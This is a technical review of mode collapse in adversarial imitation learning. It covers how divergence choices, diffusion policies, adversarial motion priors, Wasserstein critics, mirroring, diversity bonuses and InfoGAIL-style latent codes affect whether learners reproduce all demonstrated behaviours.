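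Their larger experiments add little on this question because the demonstrations came from trained policies with a single mode, which left nothing to average or drop. On six control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, reverse KL scored higher than GAIL on three and about the same on the other three. Both methods also got stuck during training until the researchers mixed the true task reward, which an imitator would not have in practice, into the learner's reward with a weight of 0.2.

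Whether the learner picks one side or drives down the middle therefore depends on which policies its policy class allows, how the divergence ranks them, and which of them the optimisation reaches. For example, if a bell curve starts exactly between two equal groups, they pull on it equally in opposite directions, so the gradient is zero and the curve can stay in the middle even if either side would score better.

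### What reverse KL requires

Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for tasks in which any one mode is good enough. The learner then fails predictably, by repeating something a demonstrator has done, although its starting point and the mixture weights determine which mode it keeps.

Reverse KL is hard to measure because its ideal discriminator depends on the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E, which grows without limit where the demonstrators rarely go. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples. The demonstrators rarely visit the obstacle, so the estimate is least reliable there, where it is most important for training the learner.

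One version of their method, which queries the demonstrators during training, has a guarantee, but its bound includes the term (1 + 1/p_min)γ, where γ is the estimation error and p_min is the demonstrators' smallest probability of taking any action in any state. The guarantee therefore covers only demonstrators who sometimes hit the obstacle. In the bandit they never pick c, so p_min is zero and the bound is infinite.

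A simpler suggestion in the same paper is to penalise anything the demonstrators are known to avoid. In the bandit, a small penalty is enough. At e = 0.28, M's Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.032 lower than A's, and M picks c 44% of the time, so any penalty above 0.032/0.44 = 0.07 per collision reverses the ranking. Someone must name the forbidden behaviour in advance, which is easy for collisions but hard for subtler errors.

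### What AIRL, FAIRL and RED reward

You can't always tell from a method's name which divergence it minimises. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) derives how an f-divergence changes when the learner visits a state slightly more often, and the same algebra works for state-action pairs. Let u be the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π for a pair. The reward that lowers the divergence fastest is u f′(u) − f(u), which gives the first three rows below, up to a constant. The last row is the reward FAIRL uses.

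| Reward | u = 3 | u = 1 | u = ⅓ | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, log(1 + u) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, log u | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | −infinity |
| Forward KL, u | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| FAIRL, −u log u | −3.30 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

The first row is GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), written in terms of u. The last column is for the forbidden action c. The penalty for c is unbounded under reverse KL, whereas under Jensen-Shannon and forward KL c only earns no reward. A learner that can't raise the probabilities of a and b without also raising that of c will therefore have some collisions under those two divergences.

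FAIRL's reward, averaged over the learner's behaviour, equals minus the forward KL, but it can rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the demonstrators choose a and b equally often and the learner picks a 60% of the time. FAIRL then gives a reward of 0.15 for a and −0.28 for b, so the next policy update makes a even more common. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that the reward favours pairs the learner already slightly overuses, and they interpret this as covering the demonstrations from the outside inwards, but in this example it moves the learner away from the demonstrators. FAIRL's good scores on single-mode tasks are therefore weak evidence about how a true forward-KL learner would handle two modes.

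AIRL pays log D − log(1 − D). With an ideal discriminator this equals log u, the reverse-KL reward, and Ghasemipour and colleagues classify it accordingly. Ni and colleagues object that the original AIRL does not use an ordinary discriminator. Its discriminator has the form

D(s,a) = e^{g(s,a)} / (e^{g(s,a)} + π(a|s))

where g is meant to be a lasting reward function that one could reuse to train another policy. If D is ideal, e^{g(s,a)} must equal u · π(a|s), which changes whenever the policy changes. So g can't be a fixed reward while D stays ideal, and Ni and colleagues conclude that AIRL does not truly minimise reverse KL.

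The objection is strongest for versions that restrict g, for example to a function of the state alone. If g is free to follow the policy, D can still become ideal and the learner still receives the reverse-KL reward, but g is then useless as a lasting description of what the demonstrators want. Ni and colleagues list AIRL as a biased approximation to forward KL between whole runs. The two papers therefore assign the same method to opposite divergences, which would predict opposite failures at an obstacle. Results reported for "AIRL" can be interpreted only if the experiment also describes the discriminator.

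Ni and colleagues tested a target with two modes, in which a simulated robot arm had to spread its fingertip positions around two goals. The existing adversarial methods converged unstably, whereas their own method, which calculates the gradient of the divergence directly, came closer to the target. In this test, they gave their method the target distribution itself, which is more information than a set of recordings provides.

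This question doesn't arise for RED, another imitation method, because it doesn't minimise an f-divergence. As Ni and colleagues describe it, RED estimates the support of the demonstrations, meaning everything the demonstrators do at all, and derives a fixed reward from that. In an ideal version, a and b would receive the same reward and c would receive none. This would discourage collisions, but a learner that always passed on the left would get as much reward as one that used both sides. The rewards would also be the same whether the demonstrators split 50/50 or 90/10, so they wouldn't encourage the learner to match the mixture weights.

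### Policies that can represent both sides

The obvious alternative to the bell curve is a policy that can have several peaks. The strongest recent tests of this idea use behaviour cloning, without a discriminator. Many test diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a short sequence of actions remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so a diffusion policy should be able to go left on one run and right on the next.

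Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that a policy trained on two equally good routes often uses only one. In their main task, Push-T, a robot must turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, and clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well. The recordings split 43 to 57 between the two directions, but the researchers balanced every training batch exactly by pairing examples with their mirror images. They trained ten policies from different random starting points and ran each one 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in its more common direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The more common direction differed between policies, which suggests that the task itself did not favour either one.

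An ideal noise-removal function, calculated directly from the demonstrations, produced both directions in roughly equal numbers with the same sampling procedure. The policy class therefore did not cause the failure; the trained networks had not learned this function. Ordinary training pairs each action sequence with random noise, so similar noisy inputs can come from sequences that go in opposite directions. The best prediction for such an input is close to the average of the two, and the network must learn to separate them sharply as the noise decreases. At the noise level where the directions separate, the trained networks' response to the difference between them was only 5.6% as strong as the ideal function's.

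Pairing each action sequence with nearby noise during training reduced the favourite direction's share from 97.6% to 65%, with no loss of performance on Push-T. Performance fell on other tasks. In a task with four ways to rotate an object, the standard policy used only three. With the new pairing, the robot also used the fourth, but it succeeded in only 40% of those attempts, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%.

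Smoothness is a second problem. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that turn noise into actions through a continuous function. If some noise values lead to the left and others to the right, the values between them must lead to something in between. In a one-dimensional example, the noise follows a standard bell curve, Δ is the width of the gap between safe left and safe right actions, and L is the largest change in action per unit of noise. A stretch of noise at least Δ/L wide then leads into the obstacle. If L is ten times Δ and the policy uses both sides equally, it crashes in at least 4% of runs. If it goes right in only 2% of runs, the minimum falls to about 0.5% because the dangerous stretch lies in the tail of the bell curve, so a smooth policy can avoid most collisions by nearly abandoning one side.

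Datres and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. The number of modes that each receive more than a share τ of the runs is at most one plus a constant times L/Δ. For τ = 1% the constant is about 545, so the limit alone rules out little, but their experiments suggest the underlying trade-off is real. They trained policies to steer round obstacles in four two-dimensional tasks. Plain regression, which predicts a single average path, failed every time. A policy that generates paths from noise succeeded in at least 99% of runs on the tasks with two and four routes. On the two tasks with sixteen routes, it found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. In those two tasks, about half of the noise between neighbouring routes led to invalid paths.

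The same study offers some evidence that one mode can be enough. In a test with a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, regression averaged the two and never succeeded, while a policy that had collapsed onto one of them succeeded 85% of the time. Datres and colleagues also estimated how many distinct options demonstrators use in a typical state of the standard robot benchmarks. The estimates were close to one, and at most 1.07 for Push-T. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, because they started every run from the one position where both directions are equally good. But a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a policy can keep two options open.

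These findings only partly carry over to adversarial imitation. The smoothness limit holds for any policy that maps noise continuously to actions, so it would also apply to such a policy trained with GAIL. The noise-pairing problem is specific to how diffusion policies learn from recordings. A discriminator would supply a correction that behaviour cloning lacks. If the demonstrators use both directions equally and the learner uses one of them 97.6% of the time, GAIL's ideal reward is 3.08 for the rare direction and 0.41 for the common one. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the learner tries, and eight of the ten Push-T policies tried only one direction in 50 runs.

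## Robots and animated characters that repeat only part of what they were shown

A learner can lose demonstrated behaviour even when reproducing all of it would give the best score. In the obstacle example, a divergence could favour one side because the available policies could not match both. A robot that learns to walk from recordings of a complete gait has a policy that can represent the whole cycle, but some robots still learn to repeat only a fragment of it. This collapse is a failure of training, and it can happen even with a single demonstrator who always moves the same way.

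### Adversarial motion priors

Much of the evidence concerns adversarial motion priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL that Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed in *AMP* for physically simulated characters in films and games. Motion capture records how a body moves but not the motor commands behind the movement, so AMP's discriminator receives pairs of successive states (s,s′) instead of state-action pairs. The discriminator provides only part of the reward, a style reward for moving like the recordings. A designer writes the other part, a simple task reward, such as one for progress through an obstacle course.

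Earlier systems used tracking, which rewards the character at each moment for matching a specific recorded frame. Tracking many clips usually requires a planner to choose which clip to follow. AMP needs no planner, because the two rewards together determine when the character runs, jumps or rolls.

AMP trains its discriminator with squared errors, aiming for +1 on recorded motion and −1 on generated motion. Rescaled to the probability D used here, the style reward is

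r = 1 − (1 − D)²

with a floor at zero. Motion that appears nowhere in the recordings earns 0, motion that the character produces exactly as often as the recordings earns 0.75, and recorded motion that it never produces would earn 1.

### How a policy gets stuck on a fragment

Suppose the recorded gait is half left steps and half right steps, and a robot has learned only the left step, which it repeats. It makes each left-step movement twice as often as the recordings do, so the ideal D is 1/3 and the reward is 0.56. A right step would earn 1. The incentive points the right way, but training can still get stuck:

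1. Early on, the policy stumbles on a fragment that the discriminator takes for recorded motion, and reinforcement learning makes that fragment more probable.
2. New runs then consist mostly of the fragment. The discriminator marks it down, but only to 0.56, because the recordings contain it too.
3. The robot's rare attempts at a right step are clumsy, and the discriminator easily recognises them as generated. A near miss and a hopeless stumble both earn about 0, so the reward does not show the policy how to improve.

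Even an attempt that starts well may earn less reward than repeating the left step. With γ = 0.99, repeating the left step earns a discounted total of about 56. A right step that earns full reward for ten time steps and then ends in a fall totals about 10. If it succeeds and leads into the complete gait, the total is about 78 under the current discriminator. So the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, which is unlikely for a movement the robot has hardly practised.

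One remedy is to start training runs at random points along the recording, so that the robot collects data in parts of the motion it would not reach by itself. AMP normally does this, but random starts require recordings detailed enough to put the robot into the recorded pose.

### A robot that people carried through a backflip

In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) trained Solo 8, a small four-legged robot, with recordings that left out its leg movements. (The first author is not the Li of InfoGAIL.) A person carried the robot, with its motors off, through a leap, a wave-like gait, a stand on the hind legs and a backflip. Cameras recorded only the speed, rotation, tilt and height of its body, in 20 recordings per motion. The robot had to learn the leg movements itself, without a task reward describing the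 motion.

In this setting, collapse means that the policy copies only a high-reward part of the reference motion. Li and colleagues made two changes to counter this and called the resulting method WASABI.

Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a Wasserstein critic, a network that gives each input an unbounded score. Training raises the average score of the recordings and lowers that of the policy's motion, while a limit on how quickly the score may change between similar inputs keeps the gap from growing indefinitely. The largest gap possible under this limit measures the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to shift the learner's distribution to match the demonstrators'. If every recorded backflip turns through 360 degrees, a robot that always manages 100 degrees is 260 away and one that always manages 300 is 60 away. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693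 in both cases, because neither robot's motion overlaps with the recordings. A well-trained classifier therefore rejects both attempts equally, but a well-trained critic can reward the partial progress. Li and colleagues argue that the critic also learns to give low scores to a fragment on which the policy has settled, so the policy has to try something else.

Their other change gave the critic several successive observations instead of two. A longer window can reveal when a fragment leads into the wrong continuation, even if each transition looks right.

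The comparison between the Wasserstein critic and a version of AMP's least-squares discriminator used dynamic time warping, which aligns two motions in time and then measures how far apart they are. Lower values are better.

| Motion | Wasserstein | Least squares | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Stand on hind legs | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

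The least-squares version was slightly better at the wave and learned the leap, but it failed at the two harder motions. On the hind-leg stand, it was further from the recordings than a robot that never moved. This fits the explanation that a classifier becomes too good at telling the robot's motion from the recordings when the robot cannot perform the motion at first.

The table does not isolate the critic's effect, though, because Li and colleagues tuned each method separately. For the backflip, the Wasserstein version received 16 observations at a time and the least-squares version only two. In a more informative second test, the demonstrations came from a simulated robot trained on a handwritten task reward, so the researchers could score the imitators on the same reward. The Wasserstein version scored higher despite its shorter window of two observations against eight. It scored 1.54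 against 1.07 on the hind-leg stand and 0.36 against 0.12 on the backflip when the discriminators received only body motion. The demonstrating policies scored 2.24 and 0.77, although Li and colleagues call the Wasserstein version's performance comparable.

The longer window had a smaller and less reliable effect. On the hind-leg stand with simulated demonstrations, lengthening the window from two observations to four and eight tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the final score for both types of discriminator. The effect on the backflip was weaker. With the hand-held demonstrations, a longer window had no clear benefit and sometimes made the robot fail at a motion it could learn with a shorter one. Li and colleagues suggest that the hand-held recordings already vary enough to discourage collapse.

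None of these metrics measures how much of the motion the robot left out. The time-warping comparison can also skip parts of a motion, so the results show better imitation but are only indirect evidence of less collapse.

### Half a gait cycle, and its mirror image

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, report a robot that repeats only part of its walking cycle. Their hardest tests use GR1, a humanoid that must follow speed commands on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, although the recordings show walking only on flat ground. They attribute the repetition to the mismatch between the recordings and the task, which lets the discriminator easily distinguish generated motion from recorded motion and makes its feedback uninformative.

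Their remedy relies on the fact that a right step is roughly a left step in a mirror. They add a mirrored copy of every transition to both the recorded and the generated data, and train the discriminator on all of it. The style reward for a transition is then the average of the rewards for the original and its mirror image:

r_sym(s,s′) = ½ [r(s,s′) + r(L(s,s′))]

where L swaps left and right. An earlier method built symmetry into the policy update instead. Wen and colleagues found that this couldn't prevent the problem, because the reward itself still favoured one side.

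The symmetry score compares the robot's motion with its mirror image, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five training runs, mirroring raised the score from 0.779 to 0.814 on flat ground, from 0.741 to 0.811 on stairs and from 0.642 to 0.722 on stepping stones. The gains are moderate and larger on the terrain that the recordings don't cover, which fits the explanation. But the score measures only left-right symmetry, not how much of the demonstrated motion the robot reproduces, so a robot standing upright and still would score 1.

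Mirroring helps less than it may seem to. If a robot makes only left steps, its mirrored data contain left and right steps in equal numbers, just like the mirrored recordings. An ideal discriminator would then not penalize the steps themselves, and the extra reward for the missing right step would disappear. However, a right step earns as much reward as an equally good left step from the first attempt. It also avoids the awkward movement back to the starting position after each left step, which still earns little reward.

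Mirroring also works only if the missing part is a reflection of the part the robot has learned, so it can't supply the second half of a backflip. With mixed demonstrators, it can add behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If every recorded driver passes a lorry on the left, adding mirrored recordings would introduce just as many drivers who pass on the right.

### Why large motion libraries make it harder

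A library may contain hundreds of clips of walking, running, jumping and getting up. Several recent works describe collapse as a common result. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) reports it for AMP on datasets with several behaviours, and *TOP* (2025) reports it for adversarial methods on large-scale data. Both introduce other designs, which is a possible source of bias, but *MimicKit* (2025), a software package that offers AMP alongside tracking, similarly warns that distribution-matching methods such as AMP are more prone to local optima, especially on highly dynamic motions.

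One possible reason lies in the reward formula. Suppose a library has N equally long clips and the character performs just one of them perfectly. The ideal D is 1/(N + 1), and the style reward is 1 − (N/(N + 1))². This is 0.56 for two clips, 0.17 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Clips that the character never performs would earn 1, so a larger library increases the incentive to diversify. But the character can collect that reward only for motions it can already perform. With a large library, its one good clip earns hardly more than flailing, which earns 0, so the task reward has more influence on which clips the character keeps. If the task is to move forward quickly, it may keep the running clips and drop the rolls. Real discriminators are less exact, but a larger library still has more separate skills to discover.

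Peng and colleagues wanted the task to determine which clips the character uses, so an animator may not need the missing rolls. Their absence is a problem if the library is meant to prepare a character for tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* compares AMP and related methods with tracking methods, which it calls feature-based. Tracking methods resist this kind of collapse because the target frame advances even if the robot falls behind, so a robot that repeats a fragment loses reward. But they give the robot less freedom to depart from the recording when the task requires it, and their transitions between clips are often abrupt. The survey recommends choosing between the two approaches based on whether fidelity, diversity or adaptability matters most.

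It also separates two problems that the robot studies treat together. Discriminator saturation means that the classifier is so confident that its reward carries no information, and the survey lists Wasserstein critics as a remedy for that. For mode collapse, it points to extra inputs that organise the motions, such as learned latent codes for skills. *HuMBLE* (2026) likewise credits skill codes, as used in AMP's successors ASE and CALM, with reducing collapse. (Chenhao Li is an author of the survey and of both robot studies, so these are not three independent accounts.)

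Class labels are a simpler extra input. If both the policy and the discriminator receive the label "walk", "run" or "jump", a robot told to run can't earn a high reward by walking. According to the survey, collapse can then happen only within a class. A robot trained on thirty people's walks under one label could still learn only one person's style.

### Rewarding behaviour that nobody has tried yet

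Quality-diversity imitation addresses the lack of exploration by training many policies instead of one and sorting them into an archive by a measured feature of their behaviour. In *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the share of time that each leg touches the ground. For a two-legged robot, this gives a 50-by-50 grid, where each cell keeps the best policy found for one combination of left-leg and right-leg values. One cell might contain an even walk and another a hop on the left leg.

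When a run lands in an empty cell, every step of that run earns a bonus:

r = −log(1 − D(s,a)) + q · [the run's cell is empty]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Wan and colleagues set q to 2. GAIL's reward is 0.69 where the learner matches the demonstrators, so the bonus nearly quadruples the reward there. Once a policy occupies the cell, the bonus for that cell disappears and the search can focus on quality.

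They tested the bonus on three simulated robots, with four demonstrations each, which they chose to be as different as possible. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a policy, and the QD-score adds up the true task reward over all of them. On the humanoid, the averages over three training runs were:

| Method | QD-score (millions) | Coverage | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
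| GAIL | 1.86 | 82% | 924 | 6,278 |
| GAIL with bonus | 5.31 | 98% | 2,166 | 5,140 |
| DiffAIL with bonus | 8.92 | 93% | 3,824 | 5,598 |
| Archive trained on the true reward | 7.38 | 62% | 4,700 | 9,636 |

DiffAIL is an adversarial method whose discriminator uses a diffusion model. With the bonus, it gets a higher QD-score than the archive that supplied the demonstrations, which was trained on the true reward. The higher score comes from filling more cells, since DiffAIL's policies are worse both on average and at their best. Across the nine pairings of three robots with three adversarial methods, the bonus produced a statistically significant gain in QD-score in five, none of which involved the HalfCheetah robot. On a four-legged robot with one measurement per leg, coverage barely changed, from 76% to 77%.

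These results depend on information that an imitator would normally lack. Wan and colleagues used the true task reward to decide which policy to keep in each cell, and performance dropped sharply in early experiments that used the learned reward instead. Someone also has to choose the feature that defines the cells.

In *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a related method that gives individual steps a bonus of 1/(1 + p), where p is the share of all visits so far that fell in the current cell. The bonus therefore never falls to zero. In their full system, it raised the QD-score by 80% on the humanoid and by 30% on a two-legged walker, with little effect on HalfCheetah. Their results with Wasserstein training also qualify the Solo 8 results. A plain Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty did almost nothing to stabilise training. The loss helped only when they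 applied it to a compressed representation of the data, where it doubled the full system's QD-score on the humanoid.

Neither method is designed to imitate demonstrations faithfully. Yu and colleagues call a learned reward "behavior-overfitted" if it favours the few behaviours in the demonstrations, but faithful imitation requires that preference. In the humanoid experiments of Wan and colleagues, GAIL with a single demonstration filled 75% of the archive's cells without the bonus and 99% with it. Most of the variety must therefore come from the search for policies to fill the archive, which the bonus extends, rather than from differences between demonstrations.

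Such variety is useful for a robot that may damage a leg and need another way to walk. In a simulation of real people, it would add behaviour that none of them showed. The archive also keeps one policy per cell regardless of how many demonstrators moved that way, so it doesn't preserve the mixture weights.

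## Overtaking on the left or the right: the latent code of InfoGAIL

A bonus for untried behaviour produces variety without linking it to kinds of demonstrator. Li and colleagues designed InfoGAIL for unlabelled recordings, such as overtaking manoeuvres in which some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. InfoGAIL trains a single policy with an extra input, the latent code c, and rewards the policy for behaving in a recognisably different way under each value of c.

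InfoGAIL assumes that each recorded run began with a code drawn at random from a prior distribution, p(c). The code selected one policy from a set of demonstrator policies, and that policy chose every action in the run. The learner imitates this process with one network, π(a|s,c). The training program draws a code before each run and keeps it fixed until the end.

The code can give the policy the memory it lacked at the two junctions, letting it turn left twice under one code and right twice under the other. The code can also prevent averaging. In Li and colleagues' driving experiments, the policy draws its actions from a single bell curve, but because the policy takes the code c as an input, the curve can have a different centre for each code.

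### Why a plain GAIL learner may ignore the code

Adding the latent code as an input to GAIL's policy does not ensure that the policy uses it. The discriminator receives state-action pairs without the code, so a policy that matches the pooled data gets the best possible score even if it ignores the code.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) had reported the same problem in image generators. One generator was given a ten-valued code and trained on handwritten digits. Without a reward for using the code, the images contained little information about it. With the reward, the information quickly rose to its maximum of log 10, or 2.30 nats, and each code value came to produce mostly one digit. Matching the values to digits afterwards gave a classifier with 5% error, although training had used no labels. InfoGAIL applies this reward to behaviour, and *UpSkill* (2026) applies a related one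 to language models to make their answers more varied.

### A lower bound on mutual information

The reward comes from the mutual information between the code and the run τ:

I(c;τ) = H(c) − H(c|τ)

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the run, and H(c|τ) is the uncertainty after seeing it. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or 0.693. If the code can be inferred from every run with 90% certainty, the remaining uncertainty is 0.325 and the mutual information is 0.368. If the code has no effect on how the car drives, the mutual information is zero.

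Calculating H(c|τ) requires P(c|τ), the probability that code c was behind run τ. InfoGAIL replaces this with the output of a second classifier, Q(c|τ). The error from doing so is a KL divergence:

E_τ[Σ_c P(c|τ) log P(c|τ)] = E_τ[Σ_c P(c|τ) log Q(c|τ)] + E_τ[KL(P(·|τ) ‖ Q(·|τ))]

The left-hand side is −H(c|τ). Since a KL divergence is never negative, dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side smaller. This gives the lower bound

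I(c;τ) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|τ)] = L_I(π,Q)

Computing the average still seems to require drawing codes from the unknown P(c|τ). Chen and colleagues avoid this by first drawing a code from the prior and then letting the policy drive with it, which produces the same combinations of code and run with the same frequencies. Training already generates runs this way, so the true code behind each one is known.

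Suppose Q assigns 80% to the likelier code in the example, when the correct probability is 90%. The bound is then 0.693 + 0.9 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.331, which is 0.037 below the true mutual information. Training Q closes this gap, while training the policy raises the mutual information itself, up to a maximum of H(c) when the code can be identified with certainty from every run.

### The objective and one round of training

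With D again high for demonstrated behaviour (the InfoGAIL paper uses the opposite labels), the objective is

E_demo[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L_I(π,Q) − λ₂H(π)

The discriminator's training pushes this expression up, and the training of the policy and Q pushes it down. The weight λ₁ sets how much the code counts, and λ₂ does the same for randomness. Q receives single state-action pairs in practice, so the policy's reward at each step, apart from the randomness term, is

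r(s,a,c) = −log(1 − D(s,a)) + λ₁ log Q(c|s,a)

Suppose D is ½ and λ₁ is 1, the value that Chen and colleagues found sufficient for discrete codes. An action that fits both codes equally well gets a reward of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, while one that reveals the true code with 99% certainty gets 0.69 − 0.01 = 0.68.

1. Draw a batch of codes from p(c) and run the policy once with each, keeping the code fixed during the run.
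2. Take equal numbers of state-action pairs from these runs and from the demonstrations.
3. Update the discriminator to tell the two sets apart. It does not receive the code.
4. Update Q on the generated pairs only, with the code behind each pair as the correct answer.
5. Update the policy with the combined reward. Li and colleagues use TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

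No step requires labels showing which demonstrator produced each recording. After training, Q can also sort the demonstrations by estimating which code would have produced each recorded state-action pair.

The method makes four assumptions:

- Someone has to choose the number of codes. With two codes and three driving styles, one style has to share a code or disappear.
- The prior must be known. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that InfoGAIL only requires the number of modes, but Li and colleagues also assume that p(c) is known before training, and they give every code an equal share. If the real groups are unequal, this can cause errors of its own.
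- Each run has one code. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) considers such methods unsuitable for people whose intentions change during a task.
- A single state-action pair has to reveal the code. A pair never contains more information about the code than the whole run does, so the bound still holds, but it can be much looser.

Inferring the code from single state-action pairs also affects how the car drives. On the approach to a lorry, drivers who will pass on the left may behave just like those who will pass on the right. If the car imitates them exactly, Q cannot infer the code, and the car's reward is 0.69λ₁ lower per step than if it already leaned to one side. The code reward therefore encourages the car to move to one side earlier than the demonstrators did. The discriminator penalises this, and λ₁ determines which effect is stronger.

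### Circles, turns and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tested the method on the three styles of circular path described earlier. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL all used the same network with a three-valued code, but only InfoGAIL had the mutual-information reward, and only InfoGAIL separated the styles, assigning one to each value of the code. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the reward, although the paper shows the results as drawings of paths, without numerical scores.

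The driving tests used TORCS, a racing simulator. The policy received camera images, the car's speed and damage, and its own two previous actions. It controlled the steering, accelerator and brake. In the task "turn", a human driver took a bend in the inside or outside lane. In "pass", the driver overtook another car on the left or right. The demonstrations were 80 runs of 100 frames each. Training started from a behaviour-cloning policy, used a Wasserstein critic as the discriminator and added a constant reward for every step the car stayed on the road.

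Early in training, the car often crashed and drove the same way under both codes. By the end, the codes produced clearly different manoeuvres in both tasks, with only a few exceptions. Li and colleagues then applied Q to the demonstrations and checked how often it sorted single state-action pairs correctly. On "turn" it was right almost every time. The results for "pass" were:

| Method | Used labels | Accuracy |
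|---|---|---|
| Chance | no | 50.0% |
| K-means clustering | no | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | no | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | no | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine | yes | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network | yes | 90.8% |

K-means, which groups similar data points, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, were both much less accurate than InfoGAIL. InfoGAIL's accuracy was more than three-quarters of the way from chance to that of the network trained on labels. Even that network got one pair in eleven wrong, possibly because some frames don't show which side the driver will choose.

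This is good evidence that the codes correspond to real differences between the demonstrations. Q had trained only on the learner's driving, so it could sort the human driving only if the two looked alike. But the figure measures how well Q recognises single frames, not how often the car passes on the correct side for its code. Results from two overtaking styles in one simulator are also little evidence of how InfoGAIL would handle a dataset with dozens of habits.

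### What plain GAIL did when overtaking

In the "pass" task, GAIL's car overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left after it had passed the other car. Li and colleagues believe this happens because the discriminator receives only state-action pairs, so the policy has to match most of the pairs but not any complete run. If they are right, the car was switching between demonstrators, as at the two junctions, and giving the policy its last two actions as input was not enough to prevent this.

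The policy's single bell curve may also have contributed. With only one bell curve, a policy that ignores its code cannot choose a side at random before it reaches the other car. One of the few ways it can cover both sides is to visit the right and then the left in the same run. The experiments do not separate these two explanations, but the latent code would help in either case.

Another result in the same paper is not evidence for the latent code, because none of the policies compared used one. The average distance driven before a collision was 1,226.68 for the policy labelled "InfoGAIL", 914.45 for GAIL and 1,203.51 for the human driver. The policies learned from 20 runs in which a human drove as fast as possible without crashing, and the gain over GAIL came from other improvements. The distance fell to 1,031.13 without a buffer that reuses earlier runs, 1,123.89 without the extra reward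 for speed and 1,177.72 without the Wasserstein critic.

### A concurrent method that starts from randomness

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, arrived at almost the same reward by a different route. They call the code an intention. Their policy should act unpredictably to an observer who does not know the code and predictably to one who does, so they maximise

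H(π(a|s)) − H(π(a|s,c))

where π(a|s) averages the policy over all codes. They then rewrite the policy with Bayes' rule as

π(a|s,c) = p(c|s,a) π(a|s) / p(c)

Taking logarithms and averaging gives H(π(a|s,c)) = −E[log p(c|s,a)] + H(π(a|s)) − H(c). The difference above is therefore E[log p(c|s,a)] + H(c), which is InfoGAIL's bound with p(c|s,a) in place of Q.

The derivation tacitly assumes that the code is independent of the state. Bayes' rule puts p(c|s) in the denominator, and the derivation replaces it with p(c). The assumption fails for a car that is already in the left lane. If every driver in that lane goes straight on, the code does not help to predict the action, and the original difference is zero. The final reward is still high, because the code can be inferred from the lane. In effect, the method rewards the policy for reaching distinctive states as well as for taking distinctive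 actions.

This is useful for overtaking, where the aim is to end up on different sides. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) makes the same choice deliberately. Its method prevents collapse when reinforcement learning fine-tunes a policy that already has several modes. It measures the information that visited states contain about the policy's noise input, so differences in action count only if they change the states that follow.

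Hausman and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. Reacher is an arm with two joints, Walker-2D is a two-legged robot and Humanoid is a more complex one with 17 degrees of freedom. The policies in the last column also had a code but no reward for making it recognisable.

| Task | With the code reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, two targets | reached both | reached one |
| Reacher, four targets | reached all four | reached two |
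| Walker-2D: run forwards, run backwards, jump | learned all three, about as well as the demonstrators | jumped under every code |
| Humanoid: run forwards, run backwards, balance | nearly matched the demonstrators, except at running backwards | balanced under every code |

Without the reward, the policy clearly collapsed, since it dropped whole tasks. The Reacher results in the table are for codes with one value per target. With a continuous code between −1 and 1, which doesn't require choosing the number of modes, the policy found both targets in the two-target task but only two in the four-target task.

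The demonstrations were shuffled state-action pairs, with no record of which pairs came from the same run. That is tolerable in these tasks because a single pair is enough to distinguish running backwards from running forwards. When a car is approaching a lorry, though, one pair may not show which of the two kinds of driver is at the wheel.

*Situated GAIL* (Kobayashi, Horii and colleagues, 2019) argues that InfoGAIL cannot handle demonstrators with different goals, such as two target positions, because the discriminator does not receive the code and so cannot tell the goals apart. In the Reacher experiments, however, a nearly identical method learned to reach several targets. The objection is correct if the aim is to recover a separate reward function for each goal, as Kobayashi and colleagues set out to do.

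### A warning sign of collapse

Hausman and colleagues recommend watching the loss of the network that predicts the code. A high or rising loss probably means that the policy is behaving the same way under different codes. For K equally likely codes, a network that learns nothing has a loss of log K, which is 0.69 for two codes and 1.39 for four. The remedy is to increase the weight of the code reward or to add noise to the discriminator's inputs, which weakens the discriminator's reward relative to the code reward.

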